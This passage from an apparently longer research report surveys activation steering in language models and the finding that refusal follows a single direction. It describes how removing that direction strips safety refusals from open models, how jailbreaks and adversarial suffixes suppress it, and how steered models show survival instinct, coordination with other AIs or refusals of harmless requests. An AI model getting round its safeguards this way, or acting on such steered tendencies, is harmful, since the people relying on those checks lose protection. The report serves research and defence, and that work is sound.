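| PreADD | 0.099 | 16.7 | 0.234 | 19.3 |
| Language model arithmetic | 0.104 | 15.8 | 0.232 | 17.9 |
| The same with a classifier | 0.090 | 16.1 | 0.205 | 18.7 |

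On RealToxicityPrompts, activation addition reduced toxicity by about 20 per cent, and only two methods reduced it more. On /pol/ the reduction was 6 per cent, the smallest of any method, and disfluency more than doubled. The best competing method, which combines the outputs of several models and adds a classifier, reduced toxicity by 37 per cent and made the text slightly more fluent.

The results were better on sentiment, where the task was to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment. Steering succeeded on 39.5 per cent of positive reviews and 34.9 per cent of negative ones, compared with 20.7 and 20.0 per cent without steering, 26.5 and 24.6 per cent with a prompt, and 47.1 and 45.9 per cent for the best competing method. Steering outperformed the prompt but raised disfluency from about 18 to 29, whereas the prompt hardly changed it.

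Turner and colleagues claimed in an earlier version that the method matched the best available results, but they now state that it does not. They found that it had a negligible effect on answers to unrelated factual questions, but they did not test its effect on reasoning. They also note that steering is less convenient than prompting because users have to choose a layer and a coefficient.

### Earlier and parallel steering methods

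Steering vectors predate the work of Turner's group. Researchers working on image generators had added a "smile" vector to make faces smile, and arithmetic with word vectors was even older. In 2020, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues used classifiers to adjust a language model's activations as it generated text. Nishant Subramani and colleagues introduced the term "steering vector" in 2022 for vectors that made a frozen language model reproduce a chosen sentence almost perfectly. They had to run gradient descent to find each new vector.

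The May post claimed to be the first to steer a language model by adding vectors found without such optimisation. Computing a vector takes only two forward passes, so a researcher can try a new idea within seconds. Task arithmetic, an earlier method, had used differences between weights in a similar way.

Kenneth Li, Martin Wattenberg and others, who had also worked on Othello-GPT, independently developed a closely related method, inference-time intervention. They trained probes to find attention heads whose activations differ between true and false statements, then shifted those activations towards their average for true statements. Their method needs dozens of labelled examples and adds the same vector at every position. They designed it only to make answers more truthful, and tested it on a truthfulness benchmark.

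### Contrastive activation addition

A single pair of prompts isolates a concept noisily because the prompts also differ in other ways. Nina Rimsky, who now publishes as Nina Panickssery, worked on this problem in a series of forum posts in 2023. One post used steering to provoke unwanted behaviour in a model, and another examined datasets about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The resulting paper, which Turner co-wrote, won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a major conference on natural language processing.

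Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built each vector from hundreds of multiple-choice questions. One question, for example, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The researchers ran the model on the question followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and again with the letter of the opposite answer. If $a(q, y)$ is the activation at the answer letter $y$ after question $q$, the steering vector is the average difference over $N$ questions:

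$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a(q_i, y_i^{+}) - a(q_i, y_i^{-})\big).$$

Averaging reduces the influence of accidental differences, by a factor of 20 for 400 questions if the differences are independent from one question to the next. The researchers then added the vector at every position after the user's prompt, whereas activation addition had changed only the first few positions.

They tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the larger model's average probability for the answer that shows the behaviour, over 50 new questions. The system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, told the model to show the behaviour.

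| Behaviour | Neither | Vector added | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
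| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The vector did better than the system prompt on four of the seven behaviours, and using it alongside the prompt helped on five. The paper claims a consistent effect, but sycophancy is an exception: adding and subtracting the vector both lowered the score. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that more effort might have produced better prompts.

The researchers also compared steering with fine-tuning, which means further training the model on the same questions. GPT-4 rated the smaller model's free-form answers, and fine-tuning alone produced more of the target behaviour than steering alone in five of seven cases. But fine-tuning failed completely on sycophancy, where training on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to free text. The researchers also had not tuned the fine-tuning settings.

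Steering appeared to reduce general ability only slightly. On a two-option version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. The lowest figure came from subtracting the hallucination vector, even though that should make a model more accurate.

The paper also reports that vectors from the base version of Llama 2, which had not been trained as a chat assistant, steered the chat version. This suggests that some of the directions exist before chat training and survive it.

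### Reliability and AxBench

An average effect can hide large differences between prompts. If steering raises the probability of a behaviour by 0.5 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the average is an increase of 0.1. Daniel Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the effects vary substantially across prompts, concepts and models. Joschka Braun and colleagues linked reliability to how cleanly the activations for positive and negative examples separate. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also looks for geometric signs that a vector will fail.

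*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that contrastive activation addition adds the same amount whether or not the model already shows the behaviour. The same coefficient can therefore lead to different results in different contexts.

Braun and colleagues had also complained, in an Alignment Forum post of 2024, that existing benchmarks tested only a few steering methods on a small scale. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, cited this criticism and built a much larger comparison. They took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope's sparse autoencoders and asked each method to work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

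$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}.$$

If any of the three ratings is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent text about weddings that doesn't answer the user's question therefore scores 0, although it would have passed the earlier test of topic steering.

Wu and colleagues also used AUROC to measure how well each method detects a concept in existing text, as Google DeepMind did in its probe comparison. The table shows averages over two layers in each of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

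| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of activations) | 0.741 | Not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of weights) | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (a learned direction) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The difference between averages is essentially the vector that Panickssery's group used, but computed from whole responses instead of single answer letters. It had the highest detection score of any method, but its steering score was about a quarter of prompting's. The linear probe was almost as good at detection but much worse at steering. A direction can therefore detect a concept very accurately and still control the model's output poorly.

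Prompting also gained much more from the larger model, with its score rising from about 0.71 to 1.07, while the score for steering with the difference between averages stayed at about 0.24. The choice of concepts may partly explain steering's low scores, because the autoencoder labels often describe particular words rather than the broad behaviours that Panickssery's group had studied. Wu and colleagues make this point about the poor results of sparse autoencoders. But all the methods were tested on the same labels, and for each concept the researchers chose the steering strength that worked best on a separate set of instructions.

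### Steering and prompting in 2026

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that popular steering methods do not reproduce what a prompt does to a model's activations. A prompt affects some tokens much more than others, but a fixed vector changes them all equally. A method that learns a separate strength for each token compared well with prompting on AxBench, though prompting was still better at complex instructions.

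*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) included that method in a comparison of 23 approaches on the same two Gemma 2 models. It measured how clearly the output expressed the concept, as well as side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. The side effects were generally worse with stronger steering and with prompts in languages other than English.

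Yang and colleagues also found that steering methods that learn their intervention from data tend to strike a better balance than those that compute it directly. Activation addition's main attraction in 2023 was that it needed no optimisation, which now looks like a disadvantage when quality matters more than speed. Steering still lets a user adjust its strength continuously, which is difficult with a prompt.

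Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, returned to contrastive activation addition and the same seven behaviours, using four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where the best positive and negative coefficients together had the largest effect. Raj selected the positive and negative coefficients separately, each time taking the one with the largest effect on the behaviour among those that kept losses on three benchmarks within a set limit. Raj then tested these settings, unchanged, on new questions. The effects on behaviour carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets of questions. They were also larger than the effects of random vectors and of vectors computed from shuffled labels, so the learned directions matter.

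The limits on lost ability were harder to meet. An intervention passed if it still changed the behaviour on new questions and kept the loss of ability within the limit on new benchmark questions.

| Permitted loss of accuracy | Interventions that passed |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 37.5% |
| 3 percentage points | 72.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 76.8% |

The first figure probably overstates the harm from steering. Raj required the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval to stay within the limit, and the benchmarks had only 1,172 to 1,500 new questions each. Suppose steering corrects the model's answers to 3 per cent of 1,500 questions and makes its answers to another 3 per cent wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the interval is more than one point below zero, so the intervention fails.

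Even interventions that met the limits sometimes damaged abilities that Raj had not used to choose the settings, which Raj tested with mathematical word problems and ordinary text prediction. The effects on behaviour also carried over unevenly from multiple-choice questions to free-form answers.

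## Refusal: one direction and its use by people who modify open models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In a post of 27 April 2024, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues claimed that this behaviour depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. When they removed the direction from a model's activations, the model mostly stopped refusing. When they added it, the model refused even harmless requests. People who modify open models soon used the finding, and Nanda, a co-author, later changed his mind about part of the argument for publishing it.

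The team first looked for a circuit and found a rough outline of one using activation patching and attribution patching, but learned little from it. Nanda, who supervised the project, recalls that the single direction was Arditi's fallback idea. Researchers already knew of such directions from work on steering. Panickssery's group had computed a refusal vector for Llama 2 that changed answers to multiple-choice questions but was not effective against refusals in free text.

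### Necessity and sufficiency

Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in many ways, so a direction that separates the two could reflect the topic of a request and play no part in the decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues reasoned that if many different harmful requests cause refusal through one shared feature, removing that feature should make a model comply with requests it normally refuses, and adding it should make the model refuse requests it normally answers. The first result would show that the feature is necessary for refusal, and the second would show that it is sufficient.

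Neither test is enough alone, because the two can give different results if refusal requires two features at once or if either of two features can produce it. The same is true of activation patching in opposite directions.

The researchers found the direction by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. To test whether refusal depended on it, they compared each model's answers with and without the direction on 100 harmful requests in ten categories, such as fraud and disinformation. They counted stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and used a separate model to classify the answers as safe or unsafe. The second measure was important because a damaged model might drop the apology and still write nothing harmful.

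To test whether adding the direction was enough to cause refusals, they used 128 harmless instructions and added the direction at its average strength on harmful requests. Using this strength avoids the main objection to steering with very large vectors. In one example they picked, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning because this would be "unethical and potentially harmful". They had chosen the direction only for its effect on removing refusals, which did not guarantee that adding it would cause them. The researchers did not find it surprising that adding the direction caused refusals. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues had added a harmfulness direction to Vicuna 13B and raised its refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points.

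### Thirteen models and their other abilities

The post covered ten models. The NeurIPS paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), appeared as a preprint less than two months later. It extended the tests to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and reported both effects again. It also found that adversarial suffixes, strings of text that make a model comply when added to a harmful request, suppress the same direction.

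Removing the direction had a weaker effect on Llama 2 when the researchers included its default system prompt. The model may therefore have another mechanism for refusal when given explicit instructions. This fits earlier work by Zheng and colleagues, cited in the post. They found that system prompts leave the separation between harmful and harmless requests largely unchanged and influence refusal by shifting activations along a different direction.

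The paper also reports tests for other damage to the models. On most ability tests, the modified models' scores stayed within the 99 per cent confidence intervals of the originals' scores, but they fell on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that chat models learn to avoid.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found the same loss on seven models, six of them newer than those in the original paper. They compared the original direction with one they optimised to affect refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. The table shows TruthfulQA scores, where higher is better.

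| Model | Unmodified | Original direction removed | Optimised direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The optimised direction does less damage in every model, so the original direction probably contains something besides refusal. The post had already said that a better method might give a cleaner direction. It made no claim about what the direction represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

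### One direction or several

A direction can pass both tests without being the only one that controls refusal. Suppose two directions contribute to refusal, and the model refuses when their values add up to more than 3.5. Harmful requests score 3 on each direction, and harmless requests score 1 on each. Removing one direction from a harmful request leaves a total of 3, so the model complies. Raising one direction to 3 on a harmless request gives a total of 4, so the model refuses. Either direction would therefore pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency.

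Wollschläger and colleagues found evidence that real models are more like this. They searched for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_N$ such that every combination

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

controls refusal. Such a set of combinations is called a cone. With two directions, it is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the directions in a cone had little effect as the number of dimensions grew.

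Perpendicular directions can still belong to the same mechanism. Removing one leaves the other unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers combine the two in non-linear ways. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the original one, the original became weaker in later layers, and removing the original also weakened the other. They therefore count two directions as independent only if removing one doesn't change the other's strength at any layer.

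Several directions met this standard and still affected refusal far more than random vectors did, though each had less effect than the ones before it. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, their effects added up, as one would expect of separate mechanisms. The effects of directions that the original method found at different layers did not. The researchers also found inputs that suppressed one of the new directions, so it responds to text and isn't a part of activation space that the model never uses.

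The search may have missed mechanisms that work very differently, because the researchers trained every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated with the original direction.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including safety refusals, unnecessary refusals and responses to requests the model cannot carry out. Each kind has its own direction, and the directions for safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble those for a lack of ability. Yet steering along any of them leads to a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affects the style of the refusal. Based on sparse autoencoders, the paper suggests that the different kinds share a core set of features and add some of their own. It therefore calls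 the single-direction account incomplete, but its steering results help explain why one direction worked so well.

Other research distinguishes refusing a request from recognising that it is harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Zou's group had seen signs of this in 2023, when jailbreak text lowered a model's refusal rate but hardly affected how well a harmfulness direction classified the requests.

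The 2024 claim is therefore right that changing one direction is often enough to switch refusal on or off, but it does not fully describe how models represent refusal.

### Modified models as evidence

Hobbyists took up the idea within weeks. On 11 May 2024, two weeks after the post, another forum author described applying it to an agent built on Llama 3 70B. Around the end of 2025, Nanda wrote in a review of *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, had about 5,000 models whose names refer to an adapted version of the technique. Three of them had more than 100,000 downloads.

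Many of the 5,000 models in Nanda's count were probably copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models with deliberately weakened safeguards on the same site, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies. The originals include models made by fine-tuning and other methods. If the search was reasonably complete, at least 1,500 of the 5,000 were copies or other derivatives. 10a Labs' figures are also uncertain, because a language model sorted the repositories and nobody checked its accuracy.

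The number of uploads shows that people wanted such models and could make them, but it is a poor measure of use. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models and cybercrime, found 11,598 of them, averaging 15,461 downloads each. Fewer than 8 per cent had more than 10,000, so a few popular models account for most of the total. 10a Labs also found that the number of applications built on uncensored models began growing quickly in mid-2025, months before a surge in new models. The growth in applications was more closely related to how easily developers could obtain and run the models than to the number of models.

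Uploading a modified model also does not show that the modification worked. 10a Labs cites a study of 8,608 uncensored models on Hugging Face, made by various methods, which found that such models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests.

Thousands of uploaded models are weaker evidence for the scientific claim than a few controlled replications, because people tend to share their successes, discard their failures, and rarely publish a comparison with the unmodified model. The uploads also bear on only half of the claim, that removing the direction suppresses refusal, since hobbyists have little reason to release a model that refuses harmless requests. They are still evidence that the effect is robust enough for people outside the original team to use on many models.

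Replications can test both halves and measure side effects. Wollschläger and colleagues did this while looking for better directions, and found that for many models, particularly in the Qwen 2.5 family, most of the candidate directions from the original method were unusable because their side effects were too large. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports running both tests as a preliminary check on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and getting the expected results. A forum reader reproduced the removal result on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model in the post, in *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms*. The reader noticed that the harmful and harmless requests were usually about unrelated subjects, so the direction might also reflect differences in topic.

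### The argument over publishing

The finding also gave people a way to change a model's weights permanently without fine-tuning it. Arditi and colleagues argued that publishing this created no new risk. Researchers had already shown that anyone could cheaply undo a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmful examples, and the developers of all the models in the post had also released versions without safety training. Arditi and colleagues hoped that showing how fragile the safeguards were would lead to better decisions about releasing more powerful models, and to more robust training.

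The main objection is that a cheaper method can increase misuse even if a more expensive one already exists. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* gives this some support, because its abstract describes the technique as simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning. The paper also concedes that the work makes misuse marginally easier, whereas the earlier post reported no new risk.

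Nanda had assumed that anyone who cared enough would fine-tune a model, and that one such person was enough, since everyone else could download the result. In his review he wrote, "I was wrong on that one", because there had been real demand for an easier method. He thought its lower cost mattered most to people with few resources, and that other people's software and tutorials had helped it spread. But he still believed that publication had made little difference to whether modified models were available, and that it had affected research much more.

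The upload figures support parts of both positions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* traces the rise in uncensored models to April 2023, a year before the post. People added 42 that month and 872 in March 2025. The post therefore did not create the demand, though the trend doesn't show how much the post added to it. Ease of use clearly matters too. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original models a month until late 2025, when someone released software that automated the technique. The average then rose to about 338, and in early 2026 more than half of all new originals were made with that software.

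These figures measure supply, and harm is harder to estimate. 10a Labs classified 411 of 1,643 applications built on uncensored models as explicitly malicious, but those models were made using many methods. The count doesn't show how many of the applications would have used a fine-tuned model if the post had never appeared. The original claim of no new risk was too strong, but the evidence doesn't establish that publication caused a substantial increase in harm.

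### Defences for open models

The same research has also informed defences. Nanda names a Meta paper on guarding against the technique as one of his favourite follow-ups. Wollschläger and colleagues point to better adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand attacks, and to monitoring a model's activations. If the activations still indicate that a request is harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed refusal, a monitor could look for that signal. This could help a company that runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the monitor.

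The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, describes technical protections for open models as still immature. It cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the training data can prevent misuse more robustly. Refusal training teaches the model to withhold dangerous knowledge but leaves it in the weights, so a change that stops the refusals can expose it. The same change exposes much less in a model that never learned the material.

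## How readers on the forums checked the results

Nobody had to approve the results in these posts before they were published. Some authors showed their work to colleagues first, but most of the checking happened in public afterwards, through votes, comments and a review that LessWrong holds a year or more later. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* describes readers' ratings as a form of "peer review". Readers caught errors and produced new results, but the forums designed most of these mechanisms to find posts worth reading, and none requires anyone to verify a claim.

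### Colleagues and supervisors

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* lists Nanda and Wes Gurnee as supervisors and acknowledges Panickssery and Daniel Paleka for conversations and review. Panickssery already knew the problem from research on Llama 2. The acknowledgments in the GPT-2-XL steering post list 19 people who gave feedback, including Chris Olah and Nanda, and credit Peli Grietzer with independently validating the post's settings.

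These readers were well qualified, but the authors chose them, and Grietzer had worked with Turner on the maze network. The acknowledgements don't record what each person checked or objected to, so they are evidence that experts saw the work, but not that anyone examined the data.

### Votes, curation and membership

LessWrong users earn points, called karma, when others vote for their posts and comments. Users with more karma can cast stronger votes. According to LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, most long-term users have a strong vote worth eight or nine points, and a few reach 14. Each further point of voting strength takes roughly twice as much karma as the last. A high score therefore means that many users, especially established ones, liked a post.

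The glitch-token post's high score had little to do with whether readers had checked its results. One reader asked why it was the tenth highest-scoring post of all time, even after adjusting for the general rise in scores. Yudkowsky had commented approvingly, but the reader took him to mean that people should do much more work of this kind, not that this example was particularly impressive. Another approving commenter began by admitting they had not done "due diligence" on the work. They valued the researchers' habit of looking for ways to break a system, which is a good reason to vote for a post but has no bearing on whether its explanation is right. Readers did the useful checking in the comments, where they traced the tokens' origins and reported which behaviours they could reproduce.

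Moderators can also "curate" a post to recommend it to more readers. The moderator who curated the steering post called the idea interesting and promising, but was very uncertain how useful it would be and hoped to see more research on it.

The Alignment Forum is more selective. If a non-member submits a post, the administrators decide within three days whether to accept it, and give at least one sentence of explanation if they reject it. Meanwhile, the post is public on LessWrong, and the administrators can use the reaction there to help them decide. The main signal is again interest. For example, they will probably accept a post that several Alignment Forum members are discussing.

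Members can promote other people's posts to the Alignment Forum, so it matters who becomes a member. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* explains that people are likely to be offered membership only after several existing members are excited by their work; working on alignment professionally isn't enough. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum?*, a person who had approved applications listed the usual routes: writing comments that members promote, doing alignment work under a name the approver recognises, or attending a suitable event.

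In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher who had summarised 70 interpretability papers with a co-author described being refused membership after a "long and opaque process". The researcher learned in the discussion that the administrators see members more as curators than as authors, and accepted the high bar, but asked for acceptance rates or examples of sufficient track records and warned against giving the impression of an "old boys' club". Under the rules, new members are people whose judgement existing members trust. This may keep the quality of discussion high, but it can also exclude a specialist from the group that decides which interpretability posts to promote, although the specialist can still comment on LessWrong.

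### The comments on GPT-2-XL steering

Readers responded to the steering post, published on 13 May 2023, with strong opinions and experiments. Thomas Kwa called it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen, and wrote that it lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 1 per cent. On 25 May he added that he now found reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat models, more impressive for what it can get systems to do. He still thought editing activations had opened up more promising directions, and he kept the post in his all-time top ten.

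Another commenter tested the post's claim that adding the "Love" vector alone worked less well than adding "Love" and subtracting "Hate". The commenter generated text both ways with a coefficient of 5 and rated the results without knowing which was which. The commenter rated "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the pair 12 times, with several ties, and rated each version more coherent 13 times. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would happen about 70 per cent of the time, so the trial gives no reason to prefer either.

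One person's rating of one pair of words can't settle the matter, but the authors had no better evidence. One of them replied that the claim came from early tests with other prompts and that there was no experiment to cite. The commenter had also suggested that the software used in the post might already remove whatever the subtraction was meant to cancel. The author pointed out that this feature doesn't change the model's computation, and the commenter withdrew the suggestion.

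One reader also looked further into French, one of the failures reported in the post. The reader combined fragments of English sentences and their French translations into sentences that began in English and ended in French. Activations from these sentences made the smallest GPT-2 switch to something that looked like French but made little sense. The reader then gave the unmodified model a French prompt, and its answer was also nonsense and drifted into Spanish. The poor French was therefore at least partly due to the model itself.

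A reader had turned a reported failure into a partial success, and an author then tried the reader's vectors on GPT-2-XL. The method made 56 additions, each with a coefficient of 1, and their combined effect was very large. Coefficients of 0.8 still worked, but 0.5 did not. The author estimated that at this strength the additions made up more than 90 per cent of the affected activations and probably overwrote what was there. The author found the approach promising but concluded that nobody had yet made the model switch to fluent French and keep making sense.

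A third reader worked on a puzzle from the post: why the anger vector still gave readable text at a coefficient of 2,000 when a wedding vector broke the text at 100. Each layer normalises the residual stream before using it. If $h$ is the original activation, $d$ the steering vector and $c$ a large coefficient, then

$$\text{LayerNorm}(h + c\,d) \approx \text{LayerNorm}(d).$$

Attention heads pass only a normalised version of the vector to the rest of the text, so beyond a certain point a larger coefficient makes hardly any difference. The original information at the steered positions is lost, but the output can stay readable if later positions don't need it. The reader supported this explanation with measurements of the vectors' lengths and with the tuned lens.

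This may also explain the failure at 100. The anger vector changed one token of its prompt, but the wedding vector changed six, so the wedding vector destroyed much more of the information the model needed. Another reader guessed instead that the two prompts used to make the wedding vector, "I talk about weddings constantly" and the same sentence with "do not", may be so similar that their difference means little when multiplied by 100. Nobody in the thread tested these explanations against each other.

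The authors added a quote to the post from the reader who had noticed that the steered model's top predictions were words that often follow "wedding". They also reorganised the discussion of earlier research after readers complained about it.

### Predictions and prediction markets

Readers had also put their expectations on record before the steering results came out. In March 2023, Turner, in *Maze-solving agents*, asked them to estimate the chances that the method would work in language models. The team had already begun experiments on GPT-2 but had not shared the results. Three readers gave full sets of predictions:

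| Prediction | Readers' probabilities | Result in the May post |
|---|---|---|
| At least one vector works in a language model | 85%, 90%, 95% | Several did |
| Working vectors can be combined | 70%, 80%, 60% | Yes, in brief tests |
| The team finds a vector for "love" | 80%, 70%, 70% | Yes |
| The team finds a vector for "speaking French" | 85%, 80%, 95% | No |

Turner had asked about four vectors, and the other two were for truth-telling and accepting death. All three readers were most confident about the French vector, which the authors reported failing to find. Without a record of these predictions, readers could easily believe afterwards that the successes and failures had been obvious.

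A reader, Martin Randall, then set up prediction markets on Manifold, a website where people bet on the outcomes of questions. Turner had chosen not to, partly because market prices might influence people's own estimates. The May post included an appendix on resolving the markets. One market, about larger models, was still open, and an author wished it had more money in it. A market with few bets gives only a rough idea of what informed people expect.

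The authors were to decide Turner's questions by their own qualitative judgement. One reader noted that the predictions were therefore about what the author would conclude. They did not test whether the author's conclusions were correct.

Turner also recorded a prediction about the maze research. Langosco's group had trained 15 networks, each with the cheese in a different-sized area of the maze, and Turner had deliberately avoided looking at results from 14 of them. Turner gave an 80 per cent chance that the cheese vector would clearly work on at least seven of the 14. It worked on nearly all of them. One was trivial because the network never went out of its way for cheese, and another gave an ambiguous result. This result is better evidence than the readers' forecasts because Turner had not used these networks to develop the method, though Turner still judged success by eye.

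### The annual review

LessWrong reviews each year's posts after a delay. LessWrong (2023) announced its review of 2022 posts on 5 December 2023, almost 16 months after Nanda and Lieberum's post on modular addition. By then readers could take later research into account.

In the review of 2023, users nominated 662 of the 6,264 posts written that year. Of the nominated posts, 209 received at least one written review and a positive vote total, and 50 entered the site's "Best of LessWrong" collection. One hundred people wrote reviews and 408 voted. In earlier years, votes from users with at least 1,000 karma had counted three times as much as other people's. The organisers replaced this rule with the strong-vote weights described above, which give a few very active users up to 14 times the basic weight.

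The steering post came 18th, and the glitch-token post, which had once been among the ten highest-scoring posts ever, came 19th. Anthropic's 2023 research on sparse autoencoders was 74th, and one of Panickssery's posts on steering was 168th. Nanda's posts on Othello and attribution patching, and the maze posts, were not in the final list. A post could drop out because nobody nominated or reviewed it, so its absence doesn't show that voters thought it was wrong. Voters also compared research with fiction, personal advice and a guide to interior decorating, which came 27th. The ranking reflects lasting value to LessWrong's readers, which depends only partly on scientific accuracy.

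The written reviews are more informative. One reviewer of the glitch-token post called the under-training explanation settled and believed the problem had mostly or entirely disappeared from current versions of the models. That may have been true of the tokens in the post, but Land and Bartolo had found under-trained tokens in every open model they tested in 2024.

A reviewer of the Anthropic research called sparse autoencoders one of the most important recent developments in interpretability. The person who wrote a well-known critique of the field had become more optimistic, mainly because of them. Months later, in March 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than linear probes. Reviews could come too early to identify a method's weaknesses, even after a year's delay.

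Authors wrote some of the frankest reviews of their own work. Sharkey regretted the estimate of more than 100,000 features in the sparse autoencoder report, and Nanda reconsidered both the grokking post and the argument for publishing the refusal result. LessWrong encourages reviews with cash prizes, and its *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists prizes of $50 to $200 for 31 reviews, including $100 for Sharkey's self-review. Authors know the weak points of their work better than most readers do, but a self-review doesn't replace an independent check.

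kave (2024), in *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages*, introduced a permanent display of each year's top 50 posts, along with prediction markets on the annual review.

### Comparison with conference review

Organisers of conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR assign several reviewers to each paper. The authors answer the reviewers' objections, and a more senior researcher recommends whether to accept the paper. This process takes months, while forum comments arrive much faster and can turn into a joint investigation, as they did with the French vector.

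Forum comments can also come from experts. A commenter reported that a reading group at DeepMind had discussed the steering post. But experts comment only if they think it is worth their time. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, praised the steering post as more thorough than almost anything else on LessWrong, but criticised how people there had treated the commenter Dan H, who had asked for a better comparison with earlier research. Steinhardt believed that replies like those to Dan H were the main reason other qualified people no longer raised such points. Explaining his view took him about an hour. Conferences also struggle to find good reviewers, but they do not depend entirely on who joins a discussion.

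Conference organisers try to keep reviewers independent by excluding close colleagues and, at many conferences, hiding the authors' names. Forum discussions have no such safeguards. The steering post thanks both Kwa, its most enthusiastic commenter, and Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong administrator who defended its treatment of earlier research. Their comments may have been fair, but a conference would probably not have chosen either of them as a reviewer.

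The biggest difference from conference review is that forum readers can't recommend rejecting a paper when its authors don't do what a critic asks. Dan H asked whether activation addition performed worse than task arithmetic, the related method that edits weights, in exchange for needing less compute. Another commenter agreed that a reviewer could reasonably ask for a direct test, for example on reducing toxicity. The authors replied at length and revised their text, but the thread contains no such test.

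Dan H at first misread the post's formatting and thought it discussed only two earlier works, when it cited 14. A participant in the argument that followed suggested treating a LessWrong post as a journal submission rather than a finished paper, with the comments as its peer review. The participant thought the site lacked a clear way to mark work as finished. Selection as a winner in the annual review came closest, but they saw room for a separate filter for work that meets academic expectations.

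Neither conference review nor forum voting normally requires anyone to rerun the experiments, since reviewers can accept a paper without opening its code and readers can vote for a post without finishing it. Readers of the steering thread could check the results because the notebooks were shared and anyone could download the model.

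## How posts became conference papers and what changed

Most of the famous forum results led to a paper, though not always by the same people. Nanda's group expanded the posts on modular addition and Othello into papers, and Arditi's group did the same for refusal. For glitch tokens and attribution patching, other researchers wrote papers that tested the idea or made it systematic. Turner's group turned the activation addition post into a preprint within about three months, then revised it for more than a year as its main claims changed.

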